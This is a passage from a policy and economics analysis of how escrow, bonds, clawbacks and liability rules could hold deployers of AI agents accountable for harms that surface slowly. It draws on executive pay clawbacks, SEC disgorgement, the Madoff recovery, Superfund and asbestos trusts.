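A 30-day hold costs little but catches almost no harms in either case. Each further year costs the same but catches fewer harms than the year before. If the median delay before harm surfaces is one year, the third year of holding adds 12.5 percentage points to the share of harms caught, and the seventh adds 0.8.

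A constant chance of discovery roughly fits the workplace frauds in the ACFE survey. Given their median time to discovery, the formula predicts that 3% would last more than five years, but the survey found 5%, so a long hold would catch slightly less than the formula predicts. The percentages also leave out harms that nobody ever discovers. If half of all harms stay hidden and the median time to discovery for the rest is five years, a three-year hold catches only 17% of all harms.

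An escrow that catches harm helps compensate victims, but it should also make the firm more careful. Under the earlier assumptions, but with a five-year median lag, the lending firm's checks cost $2 million and strict liability makes them worth only about $1.2 million to it, so it doesn't buy them.

Putting the $10 million of fees in escrow for three years adds $0.7 million to the value of the checks, which is still not enough to make the firm buy them. A seven-year escrow adds $0.9 million, which is just enough. A fifteen-year escrow adds only $0.7 million, because money that the owners can't touch for fifteen years is worth little to them, whether or not they eventually lose it. The best length is 7.3 years, the same as for the manager's bonus. If the median lag is one year, a one-year escrow is long enough to make the firm buy the checks, but a 30-day escrow is too short.

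Holding the fees doesn't stop the firm from deploying the agent, though. Even with a seven-year escrow and the checks, the firm expects to net about $1.7 million, while its customers can expect to lose $15 million. A firm that risks only its gain, and has a good chance of keeping it, still expects to profit. To be deterred, the firm would have to put more at risk, such as by posting a bond on top of the escrow.

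### Escrow, bond and clawback compared

| | Escrow | Bond | Clawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the money still there? | Yes, until release, up to the fees held | Yes, while the bond is in force, up to its amount | Only what the recipients still have |
| Who bears the capital cost? | The deployer, while its fees are locked up | The deployer, before it earns anything, or a guarantor who charges for it | Nobody in advance, but victims bear the risk that the money is gone |
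| Who decides? | The escrow holder, under agreed conditions | Whoever has authority to verify the harm | Usually a court, or the company that paid the money out |

A clawback has the advantage that careful firms pay nothing in advance, and it can recover money at any time until a legal deadline passes. If the median lag before discovery is five years, a three-year escrow holds the full $10 million for 34% of discoveries and nothing for the rest. Ignoring legal costs, a clawback would recover more on average if the owners still had more than 34% of the money when customers claimed it. With a one-year median, they would need to have kept more than 87.5%. The case for escrow is therefore strongest when harm is discovered fairly quickly or owners spend the money fast.

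Large companies often prefer to withhold pay rather than try to recover it later. Gillan and Nguyen (2018) found that 70% of companies in the S&P 500 index had holdbacks, deferred pay that a chief executive may lose by leaving without good reason or being dismissed for wrongdoing. The average was $18.4 million per company. These holdbacks are partly meant to stop executives from leaving, so they are only weak evidence about late-discovered harm.

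A bond can be larger than the fees, but a bond that large is expensive. If the lending firm had to post $30 million in cash for seven years, the cost at 8% a year would be $16.8 million, more than it earns. Requiring such a bond would shut out careful lenders along with careless ones. A guarantor, such as an insurer, can back many bonds with the same capital and charge each firm a premium. But the guarantor has to judge how risky each agent is, as a liability insurer would.

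*Resourced Authority* (2026) includes a bond in its model of how people might jointly govern AI agents. The deployer forfeits the bond if someone verifies that an authorised agent caused harm, but owes nothing more if the agent stayed within its authorised limits. This cap gives deployers a reason to join the scheme, but it also recreates the judgment-proof problem. If the lending agent stayed within its limits and the bond was $10 million, the deployer would have no reason to worry about the other $20 million of harm.

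The rule for releasing the money can matter as much as the amount. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a standard under which an escrow releases an agent's fee once its work passes an evaluation. This suits work whose quality is visible on delivery, but a loan could pass every test when the agent arranges it and still turn out badly in year five. An escrow can instead release the money on a fixed date unless a customer objects, but then customers have to notice the harm in time. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, a user who detects a broken promise files a challenge, and the provider's reserve pays out if the challenge is verified. Until then, the provider keeps the full record of what the agent did.

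The effect of delay during a dispute also depends on who holds the money. A slow decision hurts the firm while the money is in escrow, because the firm is waiting to be paid. Once the owners have the money, a slow decision helps them, and customers have to pay lawyers to get it back.

### From a manager's bonus to a firm that runs agents

An AI agent does not spend its earnings, so deferring them gives it no direct reason to behave better. The incentive has to be aimed at the deployer, which chooses the agent's target and how much to test it. Economists have already applied the theory of deferred pay to firms. *Optimal Securitization with Moral Hazard* (Hartman-Glaser, Piskorski and Tchistyi, 2009) studies a mortgage underwriter that sells loans to investors who cannot see how carefully it screened the borrowers. In its model, the best contract pays the underwriter once, after a waiting period.

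The wait before releasing the money can be short. In the published version, Hartman-Glaser and colleagues show that bundling mortgages lets investors learn about the underwriter's care more quickly. The same could be true of an agent that arranges thousands of loans. If 100 customers each have a median lag of five years and discover problems independently, the median time to the first discovery is only 18 days. But a single complaint is weak evidence of carelessness, since careful lenders get complaints too. And if all the customers overlook the harm for the same reason, 100 customers may discover it little sooner than one would.

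*Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (2015), an earlier paper by the same three economists who wrote the bonus papers, fits the lending case even better. In its model, an employee has to win customers, which the bank sees at once, and also take care that the product suits them, which becomes clear only later. When winning customers takes a lot of effort, the bank may pay part of the reward up front. A rule that forces the bank to defer that part makes it depend on how the loans turn out, so the employee takes more care. When customers are easy to win, the same rule can lead the employee to take less care. The rule is also more likely to backfire where courts already enforce liability strictly, because the bank then already has reason to want care. The lending firm earns its fees up front and faces weak liability, so it looks like a good candidate for mandatory deferral.

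But the bonus models assume that shareholders can rewrite the manager's contract, and this was the main reason long deferral backfired. Under an escrow rule for firms, the owners themselves wait for the money, and nobody above them can adjust their pay. They can still avoid the rule, much as shareholders can avoid a bonus rule by paying a manager more salary. For example, if the escrow covers only fees for the agent's work, the firm can charge less for the agent and more for opening an account.

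Shareholders who want to keep a manager with good outside options have to raise her pay to make up for the wait. Nobody has to do this for a lender, which can move to a different business or to a country without the rule. Deferral therefore works best for managers with good outside options but could drive away firms that have them. This would be a good result if only careless firms left, but the cost of locked-up capital falls on careful firms too.

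A bank failure is also public, whereas an overcharge of $1,500 may be visible only in the lender's own logs. The deferral models treat the speed of discovery as given, but a firm with money in escrow has a reason to delay discovery until the release date. If it stretched the median time to discovery from one year to five, only 34% of eventual discoveries would fall within a three-year escrow, instead of 87.5%. Levine and Smith (2010), in *The Relative Efficiency of Clawback Provisions in Compensation Contracts*, model a related problem, in which a manager can manipulate the early results that determine her bonus. An escrow for agents would need records that the deployer cannot alter or delete before the money is released.

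Escrow has an advantage when an agent or firm starts again under another name, because the money stays in the account. A reputation system works only if identities persist, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

Finally, the manager in the bonus models acts only once, while an agent keeps working. If the lending firm earned $10 million in fees every year and each year's fees were held in escrow for three years, it would soon have $30 million locked up. At 8%, this would cost $2.4 million a year, or 24% of its annual fees. But customers who discovered in year five that the agent had harmed them in year one could still claim against the fees from recent years, if the escrow terms allowed it. A rolling escrow can thus cover harms that surface long after the three years are up, provided the firm stays in business.

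## The record of securities and pay clawbacks

A clawback succeeds only if someone can find the money and has the power to take it. American and British regulators have relied on clawbacks since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s and the financial crisis of 2008, and bankruptcy trustees have used a version of them for much longer. This record gives some idea of how much money clawbacks recover, and from whom.

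### What triggers a clawback and who pays

| Mechanism | Trigger | Must the payer be at fault? | How far back it reaches | Who pays | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 304 (US) | A restatement that results from misconduct | No, but someone must have committed misconduct | Pay from the 12 months after the faulty accounts came out | Chief executive and chief financial officer | The SEC |
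| Rule 10D-1 (US) | Any restatement that corrects a significant error | No | Three fiscal years | Current and former executive officers | The company, which can lose its listing if it doesn't act |
| UK bank deferral | Misconduct, failed risk management or poor results | Not always | Four years or more, until the bank pays | Senior and risk-taking staff | The bank, under regulators' supervision |
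| UK bank clawback | Misconduct or failed risk management | Not always | At least seven years from the award | The same staff | The bank, under regulators' supervision |
| SEC disgorgement | A breach of securities law | Yes, though not always intentionally | Five or ten years | Whoever profited from the breach | The SEC, through a court |
| Fraudulent-transfer law (US) | Insolvency, after payments that cheated creditors | No | Two years under federal law, often four under state law | Whoever received the payments | Usually a bankruptcy trustee |

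The American pay rules depend on a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed, requires the two top executives to return bonuses, share awards and profits from selling the company's shares. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, can enforce this, and it must show that misconduct led to the restatement. The misconduct need not be the executive's own. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, returned $2.8 million, although the SEC never accused him of taking part in the fraud at his company.

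Section 954 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 removed the misconduct requirement for clawbacks, but the SEC did not adopt Rule 10D-1, which implements it, until 2022. The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) explains that a listed company must recover the excess incentive pay that executives received in the three fiscal years before it determined that it had to restate its accounts. This applies even to a "little r" restatement, which corrects an error too small to matter in the earlier accounts but large enough to distort the current ones. Companies had to adopt recovery policies by 1 December 2023, according to the accounting firm Grant Thornton. The rule, as reproduced by PwC, also forbids companies to reimburse executives for what they repay.

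Rule 10D-1 remains in force. On 13 November 2026 the SEC proposed to simplify what companies disclose about executive pay, but this rule is not among those it would amend. Companies would still have to recover the money, and would report the recovery under a new heading. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) points out that the existing disclosure requirements continue while the SEC takes comments. Under the proposal, most companies would also report the pay of two executives instead of five or more, which could make recoveries harder for outsiders to check.

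### A recovery with numbers

Suppose a listed lender pays its chief executive a bonus of 2% of annual profit. In March 2027 it finds that it has understated bad loans for four years and must restate its accounts.

| Year | Reported profit | Corrected profit | Bonus paid | Bonus due | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $40 million | $32 million | $800,000 | $640,000 | $160,000 |
| 2024 | $50 million | $38 million | $1,000,000 | $760,000 | $240,000 |
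| 2025 | $60 million | $50 million | $1,200,000 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| 2026 | $70 million | $66 million | $1,400,000 | $1,320,000 | $80,000 |

The company must recover $520,000, the excess for 2024 to 2026. The executive keeps the $160,000 from 2023 because it is too old to recover. She owes the full $520,000 even if she knew nothing about the error and has already paid tax on the money. If the tax rate was 40%, she had only $312,000 of it left after tax. She also keeps her salary and any shares she received just for staying in the job.

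The result depends heavily on the bonus formula. If she had instead received a flat $1 million whenever profit reached $45 million, the company would recover the whole $1 million for 2024 but nothing for 2025, when the corrected profit of $50 million still met the target. If her bonus had depended on how many customers the lender signed up, she would repay nothing.

### How often companies recover pay

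Olga Usvyatsky, who writes the accounting newsletter Deep Quarry, compiles figures on what companies disclose under Rule 10D-1. The National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) gives her figures for 2024 and 2025, and Ervine's *Clawbacks* (2026) gives those for the first half of 2026.

| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies reporting that they had corrected an error | 289 | 235 | 142 |
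| Companies reporting that they had analysed whether to recover pay | 53 | 90 | 57 |
| Companies that clawed pay back | 2 | 8 | 4 |

Over two and a half years, companies reported 666 corrections, and 14 clawbacks followed, a rate of about 2%. Among the companies that said they had done a recovery analysis, only 7% recovered anything. A few others were still working on their analyses.

An innocent explanation is that most errors did not affect anyone's bonus. The insurance broker Gallagher notes that a company can reasonably conclude it has nothing to recover if the restatement leaves its bonus measures unchanged. Some measures are also hard to recalculate. If a bonus depended on how the company's shares performed against its rivals' shares, someone has to estimate how the company's shares would have performed had investors seen the correct accounts.

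The rule also covered more pay over time, because it applies only to pay that executives received from October 2023 onward. For a company on the calendar year, a restatement in 2024 could reach only the 2023 bonus, while one in 2026 could reach three years of bonuses. This probably explains part of the rise from two clawbacks to eight. But the increase has not been steady, since there were fewer clawbacks in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025.

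A less innocent explanation is that companies do not look hard for excess pay. In 2025, only 38% of companies that reported a correction also reported a recovery analysis. Ervine finds the gap surprising because a company would seldom have good reason to report one without the other. The board that would have to demand the money back usually chose the executive and approved the bonus.

Fewer companies are reporting errors, but this is weak evidence that the rule deters errors. In May 2024 the SEC sanctioned the audit firm BF Borgers, and its clients' new auditors then found errors that it had missed. Usvyatsky thinks this inflated the number of companies reporting errors in 2024. Errors at former clients of Arthur Andersen also came to light because new auditors examined the books.

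### Deferred bonuses in British banks

British banks must hold back part of the bonus of every "material risk taker", an employee whose decisions could seriously damage the bank. The bank can cancel this part before paying it, or demand it back afterwards.

Regulators loosened the deferral rules on 16 October 2025. The Bank of England's *PS21/25*, the policy statement on the reform, describes an original plan to cut the minimum wait for the most senior managers from seven years to five. The final rules went further and set the minimum at four years for everyone, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). Banks must now defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that. Previously they had to defer 60% of the whole bonus once it reached £500,000. The deferred part of a £1 million bonus has fallen from £600,000 to £468,000.

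The new rules became mandatory for most banks on 1 January 2026, but the law firm A&O Shearman notes that banks could apply some of the changes immediately, even to earlier bonuses they had not yet paid. In the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*, regulators also said they were abolishing a further holding period of 6 to 12 months and encouraged banks to tie bonuses more closely to failures of risk management.

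Senior managers can now also receive the first instalment after one year instead of three, which matters a good deal when harm surfaces slowly. Suppose harms have a median lag of five years and a constant chance of discovery, and the bank pays the deferred bonus in equal yearly instalments. Under the old rules for the most senior managers, with payments in years three to seven, the bank would on average still have held 49% of the deferred money when someone discovered the harm. With payments in years one to four, it holds 28%. To recover more than that, the bank has to claw back money it has already paid.

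Bankers' pay has also adjusted to the rules, as the theory of deferred bonuses predicts. Under European rules, Britain capped bankers' bonuses at one or two times fixed pay until 2023. *Does the bonus cap work?* (2023), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, describes evidence that banks raised fixed pay for employees who reached the cap, so their total pay grew about as fast as their colleagues'. The underlying study used pay data from six large British banks, where only about 4% of risk takers with bonuses were close to the limit in a given year. The post also reports some evidence that deferral increased total pay, which would mean that shareholders bore part of the cost of making bankers wait.

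### Disgorgement and its time limits

Disgorgement comes closer to fitting the lending case, because the SEC can seek it from a firm as well as from an executive, even without a restatement. But it requires a breach of securities law, so an AI agent that manipulates share prices could lead to disgorgement, while one that arranges unsuitable consumer loans probably could not.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) settled a dispute about what the SEC must prove. Ongkaruck Sripetch had taken part in frauds involving at least 20 penny-stock companies. In some of these frauds, he and his partners acquired shares, promoted the companies and sold when the price rose. The SEC asked for more than $4.1 million of his profits, and he replied that it had no evidence that investors had lost money.

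On 4 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the SEC can obtain disgorgement without showing that investors lost money. Disgorgement takes what the wrongdoer gained by violating the victim's rights. An older case cited in the opinion concerned a man who opened a cave to tourists, although about a third of it lay under his neighbour's land. The neighbour had no access to the cave and lost nothing, but the court awarded him a third of the profits. An AI agent that makes small improper gains on thousands of trades creates a similar problem, since the total gain may be easy to calculate from the firm's accounts even if nobody can work out each investor's loss.

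The deadlines for seeking disgorgement are stricter. In 2017 the Court held that a five-year limit applied, rejecting the SEC's argument that there was none. After a 2020 ruling left the matter uncertain, Congress gave the SEC five years for most breaches and ten for those that require proof of a guilty state of mind, such as deliberate fraud. Both periods start when the breach occurs, not when it is discovered. The shorter limit would usually apply when an agent's owners did not suspect a flaw, even though such flaws may take the longest to find. If the median lag is five years, half of all eventual discoveries would come after the five-year limit, but only a quarter after the ten-year one.

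Winning an order is also much easier than collecting the money. In 2024 the SEC obtained orders for $6.1 billion and returned $345 million to victims, as Justice Clarence Thomas noted in a separate opinion in Sripetch. Payments in one year often come from orders made in earlier years, so the two figures don't give a recovery rate. But the SEC told the Court it had collected less than the $6.1 billion and could not say how much less. About $4 billion of the amount ordered came from a judgment against Terraform Labs, a cryptocurrency company that was already bankrupt. *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*, a lawyers' summary of the case by Cadigan, Shah and Skey (2026), reports $10.8 billion in orders for fiscal 2025, a large share of which also came from one case.

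A dispute over jury trials could also slow the SEC down. Thomas argued that disgorgement is now an ordinary legal remedy, which would entitle defendants to a jury. Federal appeals courts disagree about this, and Cadigan and colleagues expect the question to reach the Supreme Court soon.

### Madoff's investors

The largest recovery of this kind, which followed the collapse of Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme in December 2008, took back money from people who mostly believed they had earned it. Madoff had paid customers' withdrawals out of other customers' deposits and sent everyone statements showing invented profits. The scheme took about $20 billion from customers, according to *A Message from SIPA Trustee Irving H. Picard*. Picard, the trustee liquidating Madoff's firm, had recovered or secured agreements for $15.485 billion by August 2026, according to the Madoff Trustee (2026) website. Fortune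 (2018) reported that most of the cash came from suing customers who had withdrawn more than they put in.

Those suits relied on fraudulent-transfer law, which lets a trustee undo payments that a debtor made in order to cheat its creditors. The test is the debtor's intent, so the trustee can sue a recipient who knew nothing of the fraud. A recipient who took the money in good faith can keep it only up to the value he gave in exchange. The courts counted a customer's deposits as value because Madoff's firm owed him that money, but not the profits on his statements, which had never existed.

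Suppose a customer deposited $1 million in the 1990s, withdrew $900,000 by 2006 and took out another $500,000 in the two years before the collapse, leaving him $400,000 ahead. If he acted in good faith, he keeps his $1 million and returns the $400,000, even if he spent it years ago. Otherwise, he may have to return the whole $500,000. If he acted in good faith and made all his withdrawals before those two years, he returns nothing. Picard wanted to use New York law, which then covered withdrawals from the previous six years, but the courts ruled that federal protection for securities payments prevented him from using it against customers who did not know about the fraud.

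A recipient who did not know about a fraud can still lose the good-faith defence. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that the defence fails if the recipient knew facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate and a proper investigation would have exposed the fraud. The recipient also has to prove good faith. Under a similar test, the owners of a firm whose AI agent earns surprisingly high fees would take a risk by not asking why.

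Some of the Madoff money came from people whom the trustee, Picard, had accused. In 2010 the estate of Jeffry Picower, a long-standing investor, agreed to return $7.2 billion, of which $5 billion went to Picard. Picard had alleged that Picower knew or should have known about the fraud, which the family denied. That settlement accounts for about a third of everything Picard has recovered, so the total is weaker evidence of how much can be recovered from ordinary customers than it seems.

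Victims also had unusual help, because the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), which the securities industry finances, pays for the liquidation. A fee statement from the Madoff Trustee confirms that none of the cost comes out of the money recovered for customers. Picard has said that the effort would have stalled years ago without this funding. The liquidation is still going on, and he filed *Trustee's Thirty-Fifth Interim Report* (2026) with the bankruptcy court in April. In February, SIPC (2026) announced the seventeenth payment to customers, which brought their total to nearly $15.38 billion, including about $850 million that SIPC had advanced.

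The Justice Department ran a separate fund with assets the government had seized. Its beneficiaries were due to recover an average of 93.71% of their proven losses by the time it closed, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Victims of other frauds seldom recover nearly as large a share.

The same law could apply to the $10 million that the lending firm's owners took out of the company, but only if a trustee acted in time. The owners gave nothing in return, and the payout left the firm with only $8 million. That was less than it owed, even if a court halved the customers' $30 million of losses because there was only a 50% chance that anyone would discover them. A trustee can reverse such a payment without proving that anyone meant to cheat. However, the owners took the money in year one, so the two-year federal period and the four-year period in most states would both have passed by the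 end of year five. Many states allow another year from discovery if the firm intended to cheat its creditors, but these owners thought the fees were honest income.

### Whether the threat changes behaviour

A rarely used clawback could still be worthwhile if the threat of it made people more careful. Accounting researchers looked for this effect in the many American companies that adopted clawbacks voluntarily before Rule 10D-1, including about 39% of the S&P 500 by early 2010.

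deHaan, Hodge and Shevlin (2013), in *Does Voluntary Adoption of a Clawback Provision Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, studied companies that adopted a clawback between 2007 and 2009. They matched them with companies that had seemed about equally likely to adopt one but did not, and compared how each group changed. The adopters' accounts became more reliable relative to the others', with fewer restatements, and investors reacted more strongly to their earnings announcements, which suggests they trusted the figures more. Chan, Chen, Chen and Yu published similar results in 2012. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, HKUST (2012), they found fewer misstatements after adoption than before, and concluded that clawbacks were more than a signal from companies that already had good accounts.

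The same four researchers reached a less encouraging result in 2015. Managers can raise reported profit by adjusting an accounting estimate, such as assuming that fewer borrowers will default, or by changing the business itself, such as cutting research. A wrong estimate may later lead to a restatement, but cutting research never does. After companies adopted clawbacks, their managers made less use of estimates and more use of real cuts, and total earnings management did not fall. Profits and share prices improved at first, but the trend reversed after about three years. The clawbacks seem to have pushed managers towards a kind of harm that takes longer to appear and that no clawback covers.

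All of these results are hard to interpret because companies chose whether to adopt clawbacks. *Clawback provision adoption, corporate governance, and investment decisions* finds that companies are less likely to adopt one when their managers are entrenched, for example because the chief executive has served for a long time or also chairs the board. These may be the companies that need one most. Researchers can match companies on measurable traits such as size and profitability, but not on a board's private decision to clean up the accounts, which could lead it to adopt a clawback and replace the finance director in the same year. Fewer restatements may also mean that managers and auditors have become more reluctant to admit errors, because admitting one now costs someone a bonus. Most voluntary clawbacks applied only in cases of misconduct, so these studies provide little evidence about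 a no-fault rule.

Laboratory experiments avoid the selection problem because the researchers decide who faces which rule. *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment at the Bank of England in which participants made investment choices under different bonus schemes. Some received a bonus in proportion to their returns, with no penalty for losses, which encouraged them to take risks. Those who faced a bonus cap or a malus took less risk. The experiment did not test clawback, since nobody had to return money already received.

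The benefit shrank once participants had to meet a high performance target to earn a bonus. Bank Underground's *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* (2019) also reports some evidence that the cap discouraged people from searching for better projects. A second experiment, by Harris, Tanaka and Soane, had 253 participants. The cap and the malus again reduced risk-taking, but much less when bonuses depended on doing better than other participants. People took less risk when they received a bonus only if their team avoided a loss.

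In both the field studies and the experiments, people responded when their own pay was at stake, but other incentives could cancel much of the effect. A demanding target did this in the laboratory, and pressure to report higher profits seems to have done it in companies. Neither kind of evidence covers long delays well, because the experimental losses appeared within a session and the company studies mostly measured accounting errors found within a few years. Bank Underground notes that no study had clearly identified how the bonus cap affected individual bankers' risk-taking, because the data were too limited.

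### Applying clawbacks to AI agents

The most useful feature of Rule 10D-1 for AI agents is its mechanical trigger. Once the company restates its accounts, nobody has to prove what an executive knew or whether she took care, which would be difficult several years after an AI agent chose a loan. A formula sets the amount to be repaid. Under a similar rule for the lending firm, an independent auditor might review its loans and calculate what share of the fees came from unsuitable ones. If the share were 60%, the owners would return $6 million of their $10 million.

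But the lending firm's $30 million of customer losses might never cause a restatement, even if the firm were listed, because the fees were real and the firm recorded them correctly. If a court or regulator later orders refunds, accountants normally record the cost in the year when it becomes likely. They correct earlier years only if the firm overlooked or misused facts it had at the time. An agent that deletes data, pays the wrong supplier or leaks customers' details may not affect past accounts either. A clawback for agents would therefore need other triggers, such as a refund order or a failed audit. Someone outside the firm should control these triggers, because otherwise the firm could avoid a clawback by not looking for problems, as companies may already do with restatements.

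Pay clawbacks also leave most of the gain untouched. In the worked example, the lender overstated its profit by $26 million over three years and recovered $520,000. The recovered money goes to the company, so customers benefit only if they later win a claim against it. The lending firm's owners took the profit as owners, not as bonuses, so a rule about incentive pay would not reach it. Fraudulent-transfer law is a better model because it allows recovery from whoever received the money, but lets innocent recipients keep as much as they put in.

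As with escrow, taking back the gain would not be enough to deter the firm. The prospect of losing both the full $10 million and the firm's remaining $8 million in year five costs the owners about $5.5 million at the outset. Under the audit rule, which takes back only $6 million of the fees, that cost falls to about $4.2 million.

Who enforces the rule may matter as much as what it covers. Boards rarely recover pay from their own executives, and the owners of a small firm would have even less reason to recover money from themselves. Picard was independent and had a court's backing and an industry fund to pay his costs. He could also calculate each customer's gain by subtracting deposits from withdrawals. The lending firm's customers would need someone with similar funding, and the agent's records would have to be kept for as long as the right to reclaim the money lasts.

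## The record of pollution, asbestos and other slow harms

In the 1940s and early 1950s the Hooker Chemical Corporation buried industrial waste at Love Canal in Niagara Falls, New York, and a neighbourhood was later built around the site. The leaking chemicals became a national scandal only in 1978. The cleanup took 21 years and cost $400 million, according to *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020). Since then, American lawmakers have tried most of the tools that could apply to AI agents, and economists have measured the effects of several.

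### How Superfund reaches old pollution

Congress responded to Love Canal in 1980 with the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), usually called Superfund after the trust fund that pays for cleanups when no polluter can. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can clean up a toxic site and charge the polluters, or order them to do the work. Those who may have to pay include the site's present owner, whoever owned or ran it when the waste arrived, the companies that sent the waste and the hauliers who chose the site.

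Liability is strict, so the EPA does not have to prove carelessness. Courts have also applied the law to waste that companies dumped before 1980, often legally. Where nobody can separate one company's contamination from another's, liability is joint and several, meaning the EPA can collect the whole bill from any one company. That company then has to sue the others for their shares.

Joint and several liability would make a large difference in the lending case. Suppose a court holds the lender 70% responsible for the $30 million loss, the agent provider 20% and the developer 10%, but the lender has only $8 million. If each owes only its own share, customers collect $8 million from the lender, $6 million from the provider and $3 million from the developer, or $17 million in all. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the full $30 million. But even if the provider pays its own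 share, the developer would pay $16 million for a loss that was 10% its fault. The developer would therefore have a strong reason to ask who was using its model and whether they could pay damages.

CERCLA covers cleanup costs and damage to natural resources, but not illness or lost property value. People must sue for those under state law, where the deadline could pass before they knew about the contamination. In 1986 Congress added a rule that the limitation period cannot start until the claimant knew, or should have known, that a hazardous substance caused the harm. The Supreme Court held in *CTS v. Waldburger* that this rule does not delay repose periods. The EPA's deadlines for recovering its costs run from the cleanup rather than the pollution. For a long-term cleanup, it has six years to sue from the start of construction at the site.

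Under these rules, claims can last for decades, but the polluter may no longer have the money to pay them. Akey and Appel put the average cost of cleaning up a site on the EPA's priority list at $43 million. The agency brought claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against the mining company Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the EPA recovered only a fraction of what it had claimed.

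### Asbestos and the people who fell ill last

Asbestos, a heat-resistant mineral once common in insulation, ships and car brakes, takes longer to cause illness than almost any other industrial hazard. Mesothelioma, a cancer it causes, usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure. At the 10% discount rate used earlier, a dollar of damages due in 30 years costs a company less than 6 cents today, so distant lawsuits gave manufacturers little financial reason to protect workers.

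In 1973, American courts began holding manufacturers strictly liable for failing to warn workers about the dangers of asbestos. *Asbestos Litigation* (Carroll et al., RAND Corporation, 2005) estimates that by the end of 2002 about 730,000 people had filed claims, and companies and insurers had spent $70 billion. Of each dollar spent, claimants kept 42 cents, while 31 cents went to defence costs and 27 cents to the claimants' own lawyers and expenses. At least 73 companies had filed for bankruptcy by mid-2004. As the main manufacturers failed, claimants' lawyers pursued companies with weaker connections to asbestos, and the number of defendants grew to at least 8,400.

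Starting the limitation period at discovery pushed people to sue early. A worker whose X-ray showed scarring might have had only two or three years to sue, even if he felt well and would never develop cancer. Large numbers of people who were not yet seriously ill sued, and they competed for money with people who were dying. Many states later allowed a separate claim if cancer developed. The lending firm's customers could also have to choose between suing early and risking their claims if they discovered in year two that their loan rates might jump in year four.

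Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. It was still solvent, but it faced about 16,500 lawsuits and expected many more. Its reorganisation created a trust to pay victims, funded by insurance money and a large stake in the surviving business. The trust opened in 1988, paid early claimants in full and ran short of cash within about two years. It cut its payments to 10% of a claim's value in 1995 and to 5% in 2001.

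The lending firm's $8 million could run out in the same way. If customers lost $1,500 each and the firm paid claims in full as they arrived, the money would cover about 5,300 of its 20,000 customers. Customers whose loan rates jumped in year four would probably get nothing, because those who had overpaid from the first month could claim sooner.

In 1994 Congress wrote asbestos trusts into bankruptcy law and required courts to appoint a representative for people who had not yet fallen ill. In *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), the US Government Accountability Office counted 60 trusts with about $37 billion in assets. They had paid 3.3 million claims worth about $17.5 billion since 1988, though one person could claim from several trusts. The median trust paid 25% of a claim's value. An escrow for AI agents would need a similar rule to reserve part of the money for harm nobody has found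 yet.

### Old insurance policies and new exclusions

Much of the money for asbestos and pollution claims came from insurance policies that companies had bought decades earlier. These were occurrence policies, so companies could claim on them long after they had expired. In 1966 American insurers adopted standard wording that covered gradual injuries from continuous or repeated exposure as well as sudden accidents.

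Courts then had to decide when a slow injury had happened. In 1981 a federal appeals court ruled in *Keene v. INA* that asbestos damages the body from the first exposure until the disease appears, and that every policy in force during that time applied. If a worker handled asbestos from 1955 to 1965 and fell ill in 1980, the manufacturer could claim on a policy from any year between 1955 and 1980. Other courts divided the cost among the years instead. Companies hired specialists to search their archives for forgotten policies, since one from the 1950s might be worth millions.

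When insurers set the premiums for those policies, they did not expect the diseases, the cleanup law or the court rulings. Lloyd's of London, whose members had insured many of the American risks, lost about £8 billion between 1988 and 1992. Claims from old policies and a series of natural disasters were major causes.

Insurers began excluding pollution in the early 1970s, except where it was "sudden and accidental". After courts disagreed about whether a slow leak could be sudden, insurers introduced a much broader exclusion in the mid-1980s. They also offered claims-made cover for general business liability. Most ordinary business policies stayed on an occurrence basis, but claims-made cover became standard for professional liability and for the specialist policies that replaced the excluded pollution cover.

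A claims-made insurer can raise its price or stop offering cover when it expects more claims, so it is more willing to cover a risk it doesn't yet understand. But the policyholder may then lose cover before the harm is found. An occurrence policy can still pay customers' claims after the company that bought it has dissolved. Customers with late claims will lose that protection if insurers sell only claims-made cover for AI agents, or exclude AI altogether, as some now do.

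### Money set aside in advance

Regulators also require some polluters to show, before any damage appears, that they can pay for it. Under federal waste law, the owner of a hazardous-waste landfill must estimate the cost of closing it and looking after it for 30 years, and back that estimate with a trust fund, a bond, a bank's letter of credit, insurance or proof of financial strength. Landfill owners also need at least $3 million of cover per incident for gradual pollution, compared with $1 million for sudden accidents.

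Coal companies must post a bond before they start mining, and the regulator keeps part of it for at least five years after they replant the land, or ten in dry regions. Replanted land can look healthy in its first spring and then fail, so the rule ties the holding period to the time the damage takes to appear. For the lending agent, a similar rule would mean holding money until some years after the last loan.

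A company's promise to pay is less reliable than money set aside in advance, because a company that passes a test of financial strength can fail long before its obligations fall due. Some states let large coal companies guarantee their own cleanup costs without posting any money. When Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016, they had more than $2 billion of these guarantees outstanding. They replaced most of them with other arrangements as they reorganised, but regulators had little protection when the companies went bankrupt.

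Lawmakers can also require financial assurance that regulators then don't impose. In 1980, CERCLA required the EPA to write financial assurance rules for industries that posed a high risk of pollution. In 2017, the agency decided not to impose them on mines for metals such as gold and copper, and a federal court upheld the decision.
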